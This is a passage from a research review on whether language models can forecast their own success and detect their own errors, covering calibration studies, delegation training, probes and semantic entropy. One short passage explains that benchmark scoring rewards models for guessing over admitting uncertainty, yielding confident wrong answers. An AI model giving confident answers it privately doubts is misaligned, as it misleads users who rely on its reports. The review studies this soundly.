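| Halfway | 63% (0.51) | 80% (0.64) | 37% (0.52) |
| Three quarters through | 47% (0.53) | 67% (0.64) | 17% (0.52) |
| After the work | 73% (0.58) | 77% (0.51) | 61% (0.55) |
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |

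Before the models started work, their forecasts were between 35 and 77 points too high. The forecasts became less optimistic as the work went on, and Claude's average fell below its true success rate between the halfway and three-quarter points. But Claude's forecasts fell slightly more on the tasks it went on to solve than on those it failed, so the drop is not a sign that it had detected its failures.

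The AUROC figures are imprecise because there were only 100 tasks. The 95% interval for GPT's forecasts before the work is 0.50 to 0.75, and Claude's is 0.49 to 0.78. All three models had a higher AUROC before the work than after it, but none of the differences is statistically significant. The models' forecasts were also too optimistic on many of the same tasks. Before the work, all three predicted the same outcome on 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of these shared predictions were right.

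Barkan and colleagues ran a similar experiment on 499 bugs from real software projects, but asked the agent doing the work to predict after every step whether it would succeed. The Claude Sonnet models became more confident as they worked. This is the opposite of the trend Kaddour and colleagues found, possibly because they used a separate observer and prompted it to look for signs of confusion.

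The Sonnet models' AUROC rose and then fell below its starting value. They quickly became confident on tasks they went on to solve, but their confidence also gradually rose on tasks they went on to fail. Most of the OpenAI models improved their AUROC as they worked. Of the ten models tested, only GPT-4o, the weakest, became much less overconfident, and models that reasoned before acting did no better than the others.

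### Which tasks are hard for this model?

Kim and Moon tested whether models can predict how well they will do on a task. They showed each model a description and two examples of one kind of visual question, then asked how many of 100 new ones it would get right. Of the 26 open models that followed the required format, 23 overestimated themselves. On average they predicted 84% and scored 72%. Some of the strongest commercial models underestimated themselves. Gemini 3.8 Flash's predictions were 12 points too low, and Claude Sonnet 5.5's were 18 points too low.

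The models were worse at predicting which kinds of question they would find hard. Given two kinds, an open model's forecasts identified the harder one 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Using the other models' average accuracy instead identified it 94% of the time. More accurate models were no better at this prediction than less accurate ones. GPT-6.1 Terra predicted that its overall accuracy would be 86%, and it was 87%. But it expected to do worst at finding small details in large images, where it scored 94%.

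With other examples in the prompt, the figure was between 58% and 68%, still far below 94%. When Kim and Moon asked about "a typical vision-language model" instead, 59% of the answers identified the kind that was harder for the model being asked. The models therefore have some information about general difficulty that they don't use when predicting their own performance.

The models also misjudged how changes to the images would affect their accuracy. On counting questions, 22 of 27 open models predicted nearly the same accuracy for photographs with 21 to 50 objects as for those with one to three, though all of them did worse on the crowded ones. For blurred images, most expected too large a drop, often to zero, even though guessing would still get some multiple-choice questions right.

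To isolate knowledge of a model's particular weaknesses, Kim and Moon removed whatever could be explained by the other models' average accuracy $R_k$ on each kind:

$$\text{accuracy}_k = \alpha + \beta R_k + e_k, \qquad \text{forecast}_k = \alpha' + \beta' R_k + d_k$$

Here $e_k$ is positive where the model does better than the other models' results suggest, and $d_k$ is positive where it forecasts that it will. The score is the correlation between the two. For example, GLM-4.6V-Flash did 6 points better at reading text than the other models' results suggested and 5 points worse at visual mathematics, and its forecasts deviated in the same directions. But it did 8 points better at finding small details, where its forecast was 4 points too low by the same standard. Its score over all 11 kinds was 0.33.

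The open models' forecasts of their own success scored 0.12 on average. Replacing each model's forecasts with those that other models had made about themselves lowered the average to −0.01, but the 95% interval for the difference just includes zero. With other examples, the models' own forecasts scored between 0.02 and 0.05. The forecasts therefore show little self-knowledge, if any.

### Learning from marked answers

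A track record is the usual remedy for a predictor that cannot judge itself by its own lights. Kim and Moon added one to the prompt: a list of questions of the same kind that the model had already answered, with each answer marked right or wrong. The table gives the average error of the open models' predicted accuracy, in percentage points:

| Answers in the record | Forecast with marks | Forecast without marks | Repeating the record's accuracy | Record combined with other models' accuracy |
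|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0 | | | |
| 2 | 20.6 | 22.8 | 25.4 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 15.5 | 20.4 | 16.3 | 7.0 |
| 15 | 12.3 | 18.8 | 8.7 | 5.8 |

Showing the models fifteen of their own answers with marks nearly halved the error, so they did use the feedback. Most of the benefit came from the marks, since the same answers without marks reduced the error only to 18.8 points. The models could hardly tell from their own answers how well they had done.

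But the models would have predicted even more accurately by copying the accuracy shown in their records. Poor counting doesn't explain this, because the error was still 11.8 points when Kim and Moon replaced the list with a single line giving the number of right answers. Of the forecasts that differed from the accuracy in that line, 89% were higher. The more accurate models roughly matched their records, while the less accurate ones mostly predicted higher accuracy than their records showed.

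The effect of the feedback also didn't depend on a model recognising its own work. When Kim and Moon showed a model another model's record and presented it as its own, the forecast moved towards that record by 5.4 points for every 10 points of difference between the two records.

Copying is a bad strategy when the record is short, because two answers can only give 0%, 50% or 100%. A better forecaster would combine the record with what is already known about the task. Suppose other models average 70% and the forecaster gives that figure the weight of 20 answers. After $c$ right answers out of $n$, the estimate is

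$$\frac{20 \times 0.7 + c}{20 + n}$$

Two right answers out of two then give an estimate of 73%, and nine out of 15 give 66%. The last column of the table uses a method of this type. The method's error with two marked answers was smaller than the models' own error with 15, though the models' prompts did not include the other models' results.

In ordinary use, feedback is often missing or wrong. In *LADDER*, Yin, Liang and colleagues (2026) had 18 models answer multiple-choice questions from 20 subjects in sessions of 50. A simulated user confirmed some answers, corrected others and was sometimes vague or mistaken. Each model then read the conversation and estimated its accuracy in every subject.

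For 15 of the 18 models, these estimates were worse than the ones they gave without any history. GLM-5's average error rose from 10 to 43 points, and GPT-5.5's rose from 14 to 16. Qwen3.6-Plus was one of the three exceptions, and its error fell from 28 to 18. All 18 models repeated their true accuracies perfectly when the prompt contained them, so they had difficulty working them out from the conversation, not reporting them.

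A further test on three models separated counting from judging the feedback. With every mark correct, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro missed their true accuracies by only about 1 point, while the much weaker Qwen2.5-7B missed by 17. With 30% of the marks flipped, the errors of the two strong models rose to 29 and 24 points. That is about what copying would produce, since a model that is right 93% of the time would appear to be right

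$$0.93 \times 0.7 + 0.07 \times 0.3 = 67\%$$

of the time. The strong models counted well but seem to have taken the false marks at face value. Flipped marks distort a weak model's record much less. An accuracy of 60% would appear as 54%, and Qwen2.5-7B's error actually fell to 11 points.

The scores in the main test also make weak models look worse at self-assessment than they are. The test spreads 50 questions over 20 subjects, so a model's measured accuracy in a subject often rests on two or three answers. If a model were right 60% of the time in every subject and predicted exactly that, its estimates would still miss the measured accuracy by an average of 29 points with two answers per subject. For a model that is right 93% of the time, the average error would be only 12 points. Without any history, Llama-3-8B, which is right 58% of the time, had an error of 27 points, so most of its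 error could be chance.

Such small samples also help to explain why, for 14 of the models, using the overall share of positive feedback for every subject beat four methods that estimated each subject separately. In another test, Yin and colleagues used the results on four questions per subject to predict accuracy on the next four. Each subject's own accuracy was a better predictor than overall accuracy in only two of six comparisons.

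### Asking about effort

Another approach is to ask models something other than how confident they are. Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, had 12 models complete 38 tasks and then rate each answer from 1 to 10 on seven scales, including confidence, ability and the effort it had required. The researchers treated high effort as a sign of failure. Effort and ability usually separated right answers from wrong ones at least as well as confidence did. Effort was most useful for reasoning tasks, while ability and confidence were more useful for recalling facts.

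On average, the best scale for each model had an AUROC 7 to 10 points higher than confidence. This somewhat exaggerates the advantage, because confidence was one of the seven scales, so the best scale could never do worse than it. Effort also looked better calibrated, but an effort rating of 4 out of 10 doesn't mean a 60% chance of success, so users would still need labelled answers to convert ratings into probabilities.

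These ratings came after the answers. To test forecasts, Bhattacharyya and colleagues let models decline hard questions, in some cases after first considering their confidence, the effort required or their ability. The table gives the accuracy on the questions they chose to answer:

| Instruction | GPT-5.2 mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
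| Must answer | 38.5% | 28.2% | 38.2% | 52.4% | 26.6% |
| May decline | 44.8% | 32.2% | 44.4% | 52.5% | 27.4% |
| Consider confidence | 45.6% | 35.2% | 45.7% | 52.8% | 27.8% |
| Consider effort | 45.7% | 39.4% | 46.9% | 53.0% | 27.0% |
| Consider all three | 45.8% | 41.5% | 53.4% | 53.2% | 29.3% |

Claude, DeepSeek and GPT had some ability to predict failure, since declining at random would have left their accuracy unchanged. Considering effort helped Claude most, but part of the gain may come from declining more questions rather than choosing them better. The paper's measure of decision quality doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because it rewards frequent refusal on hard questions. Claude scored 0.59 after considering effort but would have scored 0.84 by declining everything. Gemini's accuracy hardly changed, although its ratings gave some indication of which questions it would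 fail.

Larger models gave lower effort ratings on the same tasks, which suggests that the ratings depend on the model as well as the question. But larger models could simply be giving lower ratings to every task. Effort ratings still predicted failure after Bhattacharyya and colleagues accounted for outside ratings of difficulty. This is better evidence that effort ratings reflect something about the model itself, though the outside ratings may miss some of what makes a question hard for every model.

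### Training a model to delegate

Training can also improve a model's forecasts, but it changes the model whose ability they describe. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained models to decide, before attempting a question, whether to solve it or delegate it to a stronger system. They sampled five answers to each question from the model and counted a mathematics question as solvable if at least one answer was right, and a multiple-choice science question if at least three were.

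One method trained the model to reproduce the correct decision, "solve" or "delegate". Another used reinforcement learning. The model wrote reasoning and a decision, and received a reward of 1 if the decision was correct and −1 if not. After training, Yang and colleagues retested the model to see which questions it could now solve. They scored its decisions with macro F1, which weights the two decisions equally. A perfect score is 1, and a model that always tries to solve the question gets at most 0.5.

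| Model, mathematics | Score before training | Score, decisions only | Score, reinforcement learning | Ability kept, decisions only | Ability kept, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 10.5% | 98.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.80 | 13.3% | 100.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 84.3% | 100.9% |
| OLMo2-7B | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.89 | 2.1% | 101.9% |

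Training on the decisions alone often removed most of the model's ability to solve problems. During Qwen3-4B's science training, the decisions increasingly matched what the original model could do, while the trained model's ability declined. Training on written reasoning as well as the decision reduced ability less. Reinforcement learning kept ability almost unchanged on average and usually gave the best decisions, though the gains in science were smaller. For Qwen3-14B, reinforcement learning raised the science score from 0.45 to 0.57, and training on written reasoning did slightly better.

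A model can again learn how often it succeeds overall without learning which questions it can solve. After training on reasoning written by a stronger model, Qwen3-4B chose to attempt 82.4% of the mathematics questions and could solve 81.8%. But only 79.0% of its decisions were right, fewer than if it had attempted every question. With reinforcement learning, 87.8% were right. On the same questions, the trained forecasts scored 0.80, compared with 0.78 for a method that generated five full answers and checked whether they agreed.

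Yang and colleagues report that the trained decisions also transferred to other subjects and datasets. However, a model may only need to recognise difficult questions to make good decisions. Their mathematics set mixes school word problems with competition problems, and a model could delegate sensibly by learning to tell these apart.

Kim and Moon tested this possibility in vision-language models by training three of them to predict either their own accuracy or another model's. Training on their own results corrected their estimates of their overall accuracy, even on kinds of question they had not seen in training. They overestimated it by 13 to 16 points before training and were within about 2 points afterwards. But when comparing two kinds of question, they picked the one they would do better on only 48% to 68% of the time. Models trained on another model's results made these comparisons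 about as well, though their overall estimates shifted towards that model's accuracy. The models therefore learned mainly their overall accuracy from training on their own results.

### What the first few answers reveal

Information about a model's particular weaknesses does appear once it starts answering questions. Kim and Moon had each model answer five questions of every kind, without telling it whether it was right, and averaged the probability it gave to its own answers. This average scored 0.26, compared with 0.12 for the forecasts, and the score was positive for 23 of 26 open models. Using all the questions raised the score to 0.36. Other models' probabilities on the same questions scored about zero, so the signal is specific to the model and doesn't just reflect how hard the questions are.

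GPT-6 Luna scored 0.46 with five questions per kind and 0.78 with all the questions, although its forecasts had scored −0.03. The confidence that the models stated when asked right after each answer scored only 0.13, so users would have to read the token probabilities themselves. Only two of the six commercial models made these available.

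## Is checking an answer easier than producing it?

A model's token probabilities while it answers reveal more about its weaknesses than its forecasts do (see the previous section), and having it review its finished answer might reveal still more. If checking an answer is easier than producing one, a model that often fails to answer correctly could still be good at recognising wrong answers.

For some tasks, checking an answer is clearly easier than producing it. Suppose someone must find two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051. She may try many divisors before she finds 83 and 97, but one multiplication confirms them. If she answers 79 and 101 instead, multiplying them gives 7,979, so she discovers her mistake without knowing the right answer.

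Checking a stranger's birthday takes the same knowledge as recalling it, because nothing about the date 15 June shows whether the stranger was born on it. People who don't know the birthday can still be almost certain that their guess is wrong, because 364 of the 365 dates are. They can't pick the right date out of a list, but they can tell that their guess is less reliable than their answers about their own family's birthdays. Experiments on checking often measure only one of these two abilities.

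### Generation error and judging error

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a model's errors in producing text are linked to its errors in judging it. Their theorem concerns base models, which have been trained only to predict text. For each prompt $c$, the plausible responses divide into valid ones, $V_c$, and errors, $E_c$. They assume that the training text contains only valid responses. The probability that the model generates an error is $\text{err}$.

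In the judging task, half of the examples are valid responses from the training distribution $p$, and half are errors drawn uniformly at random from $E_c$. The model becomes a judge by a simple rule: accept a response if the model gives it a probability above $1/K$, where $K$ is the smallest number of possible errors for any prompt. If $\text{err}_{\text{judge}}$ is the share of examples that this judge gets wrong, then

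$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{judge}} - \frac{\max_c |V_c|}{\min_c |E_c|} - \delta$$

The fraction is small when wrong answers greatly outnumber right ones. For birthdays, with "I don't know" counted as a second valid response, it is 2/364, or about half a percentage point. The last term compares how much probability the model $\hat p$ and the training text $p$ give to the set $A$ of responses that the judge accepts:

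$$\delta = |\hat p(A) - p(A)|$$

Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary training keeps $\delta$ small because, if $\delta$ were large, scaling the probabilities of all accepted responses up or down together would reduce the training loss. This kind of calibration concerns how often the model generates certain text, not its confidence that an answer is right.

The proof considers accepted and rejected responses separately. An error that the judge wrongly accepts makes up at most $1/(2K)$ of the judging examples for its prompt. The model generates that error with probability above $1/K$, because otherwise the judge would reject it. Wrong acceptances therefore add at least twice as much to the generation error as to the judging error.

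Now suppose the judge wrongly rejects valid responses that make up a share $b$ of the training text, and so $b/2$ of the judging examples. The model must put at least $b - \delta$ of its probability on rejected responses. Each rejected response has probability at most $1/K$, so the valid ones account for at most $\max_c|V_c|/K$ in total, and the rest must be errors. Adding the two parts gives the theorem.

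A model with no information about birthdays gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is below the judge's threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date and gets half of the examples wrong. If "I don't know" is not an option, the theorem implies a generation error of at least 99.7%. The actual error is 364/365, also 99.7%.

Any judge based on the model's probabilities will, on average, get exactly half of the examples wrong when the birthdays never appear in the training text, because those probabilities can't depend on dates the model had no chance to learn. Kalai and colleagues use this to predict how often base models will make up answers about facts that follow no pattern. The error rate should be at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, which statisticians use to estimate how many never appear. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once,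 a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) gave an earlier version of this result that didn't include prompts or "I don't know" responses.

### What the theorem leaves open

In *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation*, Hedna (2026) uses the theorem to support the idea that a model can often recognise that its own answer is wrong even when it can't reliably produce the right one. But the guarantee is weakest for the weakest models, because the theorem implies that the judging error is at most about half the generation error. For a model that is wrong every time, that limit is 50%, which a coin toss would achieve.

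The judging task also uses random errors, unlike the ones a model makes itself. Suppose a model gives the correct date of someone's birthday a probability of 0.4 and one wrong date 0.6. The judge accepts both dates and rejects the other 363, so it gets only about one judging example in 700 wrong. But when it judges the model's own answers, it accepts all of them, including the 60% that are wrong.

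Even the factor of two depends on there being many possible answers. For multiple-choice questions with one right answer among $C$ options, Kalai and colleagues prove that

$$\text{err} \ge 2\Bigl(1 - \frac1C\Bigr)\,\text{opt}$$

where $\text{opt}$ is the lowest judging error that any model of the same type could achieve with any threshold. With two options the factor is 1, so the bound no longer suggests that judging is easier.

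Hedna's own method, which does not need the theorem, trains a model's stated confidence towards P(True), the probability the model assigns to its answer being true. P(True) is often better calibrated than stated confidence. In four small models, this training reduced expected calibration error (ECE) by 56% to 78% without labelled data.

The theorem also allows a model to avoid errors by answering "I don't know" to every birthday question, though its $\delta$ is then large. Kalai and colleagues argue that common benchmarks discourage this, because they give zero points both for a wrong answer and for "I don't know". A model trained to score well should therefore guess even when the guess is almost certainly wrong. If a right answer added 1 point and a wrong one subtracted 9, answering would raise the expected score only when the chance of being right was above 90%. A confident-sounding wrong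 answer may therefore come from a model that had already assigned that answer a low probability of being right.

### Asking a model to correct itself

In early experiments, asking models to review their answers did not make the answers better, which suggests that the models checked them poorly. Huang and colleagues concluded in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) that the models of the time could not improve their reasoning without outside feedback. *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* (2024) summarises their result as a drop in performance on every benchmark. In *Are You Sure?* (2023), performance also dropped after a simulated user challenged a model's answer. Feedback that contained new information, such as the result of running a program, helped models correct their code.

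A model can detect some of its errors and still become less accurate after reviewing its answers. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right. On review, it changes 30% of its wrong answers, half of them to the right one, and changes 10% of its right answers to wrong ones. It gains 3 right answers and loses 8, so its accuracy falls to 75%. Yet it was three times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one, so a user could have treated each change as a warning that the original answer might be wrong.

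With the same rates, a model that started with 20 right answers would gain 12 and lose 2. A weak model has more errors to fix and fewer right answers to spoil, though it would probably find the right replacement less often. Self-correction experiments therefore measure the ability to notice errors together with the ability to repair them, and how much each affects the result depends on the starting accuracy.

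### Which models gain from checking?

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, removed the repair step. They sampled 128 answers to each question, had a model score every answer once, and kept the answers with high scores. The generation-verification gap is the improvement that results:

$$\text{gap} = \text{accuracy of the kept answers} - \text{accuracy of all answers}$$

They tested base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. They report that on mathematics problems, almost no method of checking helped the smallest models, even though some of those models' answers were right. When models justified each score before giving it, the gain from checking, as a share of the possible improvement, rose steadily with the computing power used to train the model.

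The method of checking matters, however. In the paper's comparison of combined methods, the smallest Qwen-2 model gained 3.4 points when it labelled answers "correct" or "incorrect", and the largest gained 2.4. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that small models can't benefit. The large model had less room to improve, which is why Song and colleagues prefer the relative gap.

They also let models check each other. For the same set of answers, the gap grew with the size of the checker. With the same checker, the gap shrank as the answering model grew, because larger models' mistakes were harder to spot. Kadavath and colleagues had seen both tendencies when models judged answers by P(True). A small model that checked a larger one's answers did not always improve them.

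Two further tasks resemble the factorisation and the birthday. One was a small sudoku with a 4-by-4 grid, which anyone can check by looking for repeated numbers. The other was trivia. The table shows accuracy and the gap in percentage points for three Qwen-2 models:

| Parameters | Sudoku accuracy | Sudoku gap | Trivia accuracy | Trivia gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.6% | 0.0 | 13.9% | 0.0 |
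| 7 billion | 2.1% | −0.1 | 29.1% | 0.8 |
| 72 billion | 8.8% | 17.0 | 41.5% | 0.3 |

Checking a sudoku solution is easy, but it helped only the largest model, nearly tripling its accuracy. Song and colleagues suggest that the smaller models lacked the reasoning needed to carry out the check, and had probably seen far fewer examples of checked sudokus than of checked mathematics.

No model gained much on trivia, as we would expect from the birthday argument. But Song and colleagues define the gap by comparing answers to the same question. Suppose a model always answers half of the questions correctly and always gives the same wrong answer to each of the others. The gap would be zero even if a checker scored every answer perfectly, because choosing among identical answers changes nothing, yet those scores would have an AUROC of 1 across all the questions. A gap near zero is therefore compatible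 with the AUROC of 0.864 that Kadavath and colleagues measured when they trained a model to predict which trivia questions it could answer.

### Recognising a fact before recalling it

People often recognise a name they couldn't have recalled. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, found something similar in language models. They invented 150 facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease, and trained eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on ten paraphrases of each. As training went on, they asked the models to supply each answer and, separately, to accept the right answer and reject a wrong one.

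Guessing gets half of such yes-or-no questions right but almost never produces the correct invented name, so higher accuracy at judging would mean little by itself. More informatively, models could judge answers well above chance while they still produced almost none of them. In most models the difference disappeared with more training. When Davidson and colleagues continued training on unrelated facts, the models lost the ability to produce the old answers sooner than the ability to recognise them.

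They tested GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 for the same pattern, using share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models could neither recognise nor produce the right figure for the least documented facts. They could recognise but not produce it for facts with more coverage, and could do both for facts with the most coverage. A birthday that appears a few times in the training data may therefore be easier to check than to recall, unlike one that never appears.

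But the researchers supplied the wrong answers in these tests. A model would probably accept a wrong name that it had produced itself. Models can also accept outdated answers that they no longer produce. After Davidson and colleagues retrained the models with a new answer to an old question, the models produced only the new answer but accepted both. Such a model would confirm an outdated fact in a user's draft.

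### Does a model judge its own answers best?

A model might have information about its own answers that no other judge has. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Generalized Correctness Models* with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They trained each model to predict which multiple-choice questions it would answer correctly and which the other model would. When predicting, the models saw only the questions. Llama predicted its own success with 69.35% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 69.0%.

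When the judges could also read the answers, Qwen was better than Llama at judging both models' answers. Qwen answers more of these questions correctly, 72% against Llama's 66%, so it is more likely to detect a wrong answer. Xiao and colleagues found the same pattern with other pairs of models and without training. The judge's knowledge of the subject mattered more than whether it had written the answers.

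They then trained Qwen3-8B as a judge on marked answers, either from one model or from eight. The table gives the AUROC of its judgements, next to a P(True) score that needs no training:

| Answers from | P(True), untrained | Trained on that model's answers | Trained on eight models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.807 | 0.857 | 0.890 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.707 | 0.811 | 0.865 |

The judge trained on eight models also had an AUROC 0.265 higher than Llama 3 70B's confidence in its own answers, though Llama is almost nine times its size. A smaller model can therefore judge a larger one well if it has been trained on marked answers. Part of this judge's advantage over those trained on a single model may come from being trained on eight times as many answers.

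The wording of an answer helped the judge a great deal, but identifying the model that wrote it made no meaningful difference. The judge had learned general signs of error, and it was less reliable on a different set of questions until the researchers recalibrated it with a few labelled examples. Like the loss predictors described earlier, it needs known outcomes to learn from.

These results don't entirely rule out private information. Kim and Moon found signs of a model's particular weaknesses in its token probabilities, which arise while the model writes its answer. A judge that reads only the finished text doesn't see these probabilities, so asking a model to judge its own text may be a poor way to reach that information.

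### Errors that are visible inside the network

Researchers can also look for signs of error in a model's internal activations, the numbers its layers compute. They usually use a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on those numbers. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave small Qwen and Llama models multi-step arithmetic problems. In some conversations, they replaced the model's answer to an earlier step with a wrong one, for example by adding 1 or multiplying by 10.

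A probe distinguished the altered conversations from the originals with an AUROC above 0.98 in all five versions tested. It also recognised types of mistake left out of its training, with an AUROC above 0.91. But among the altered conversations, it could not predict when the model would give a wrong final answer to a problem it had solved without the injected mistake (AUROC between 0.47 and 0.53).

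The activations may still contain a sign of the coming failure. Goel and colleagues trained the probe to detect injected mistakes, and every conversation in the failure test contained one. If the probe gives them all similarly high scores, it can't rank them. A probe trained on failures might do better. Each AUROC is also imprecise, because four of the five versions solved only 23% to 31% of the unaltered problems and the fifth solved even fewer, so few cases could count as failures.

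One of the five versions was Qwen3-4B with extended reasoning turned on. The probe detected the injected mistakes as well as before, but accuracy on the altered problems dropped from 27.9% to 1.2%. Accuracy on the unaltered problems also dropped, from 29.1% to 12.8%, so something besides the injected mistakes was interfering with the answers. The experiment is therefore poor evidence about whether reasoning helps a model act on an error.

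In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) trained probes to find the right answer instead. Each prompt contained eight names paired with eight actions, then 64 random tokens, then a question about which action belonged to one of the names. The right answer was always in the prompt, so a wrong answer meant the model had failed to use it.

The researchers tested 16 models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters, and 14 made enough errors to analyse. On trials a model got wrong, the probe found the right action 32% of the time on average, compared with 12.5% for a random guess among the eight actions. When the researchers changed only the name in the question, the probe's answer usually changed too, so the probe was not just picking up the latest action in the prompt.

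The probe succeeded on a larger share of failed trials in more accurate models, with a rank correlation of 0.63 over the 14 models. When the weakest models failed, the probe recovered the right answer from their activations little more often than chance. This gives some support to the view that poor performers have less information for detecting their errors. But 14 models on one artificial task are not enough to establish this, and a linear probe may miss information stored in a more complicated form.

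Ravulapalli and colleagues turned the probe into an error detector by comparing its answer with the model's. Its score is

$$s = \begin{cases} +\,\text{probe confidence} & \text{if the two answers agree} \\ -\,\text{probe confidence} & \text{if they differ}\end{cases}$$

On average, this score had an AUROC 0.079 higher than the model's own confidence. It worked where the arithmetic probe had failed because confident disagreement about the answer is direct evidence of an error, whereas an earlier mistake in the conversation may not affect the result. However, the score was not clearly better than entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible actions and requires no probe or labelled examples.

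The researchers could also use the recovered answers to correct some failures. Shifting a model's activations towards the action the probe had found raised accuracy in all eight models they tried, by an average of 17 points. The shift also made 3% to 36% of the previously correct answers wrong.

### Mistakes that repeat

Another way to check an answer is to ask the question several times and see whether the answers agree. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a refined version. It sorts the sampled answers into groups with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer, and measures how widely the samples spread over the groups. If a share $p_g$ of the samples falls in group $g$,

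$$H = -\sum_g p_g \log_2 p_g$$

Three samples with three different meanings give 1.58 bits, and three with the same meaning give 0.

Spread among a model's answers is a good warning when the model is guessing. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of one of the paper's authors and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong. But entropy measures only how much the answers vary, not whether they are right. If a model has learned a false date and repeats it every time, its entropy is 0, the same as for a date it has learned correctly, and taking more samples won't reveal the error.

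These repeated mistakes limit how well agreement can separate right answers from errors. An error that the model repeats every time has the highest possible agreement, so at best it ties with a right answer. If a share $r$ of the errors is of this kind, then

$$\text{AUROC} \le 1 - \frac{r}{2}$$

For the errors the models repeated in the trivia test by Meyer and colleagues, the limit is 0.78 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.88 for Claude Sonnet 5. Both models scored below their limits because their right answers sometimes varied too.

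Training a model on its own checked answers can make this worse. When Song and colleagues repeated this training, the gain from checking almost vanished within two or three rounds, and the answers became less varied. They suggest that the models failed to recognise rare right answers and settled on common wrong ones. A user who then looked for disagreement among the answers would find less of it, even though some errors remained.

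A check that doesn't depend on variation between samples can catch some of these errors. Ravulapalli and colleagues' probe score had an average AUROC 0.065 higher than agreement among 16 samples. Using a different procedure to answer can also help. When asked how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in all ten attempts, so a majority vote would have been wrong. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled out the word, examined each letter and correctly counted one.
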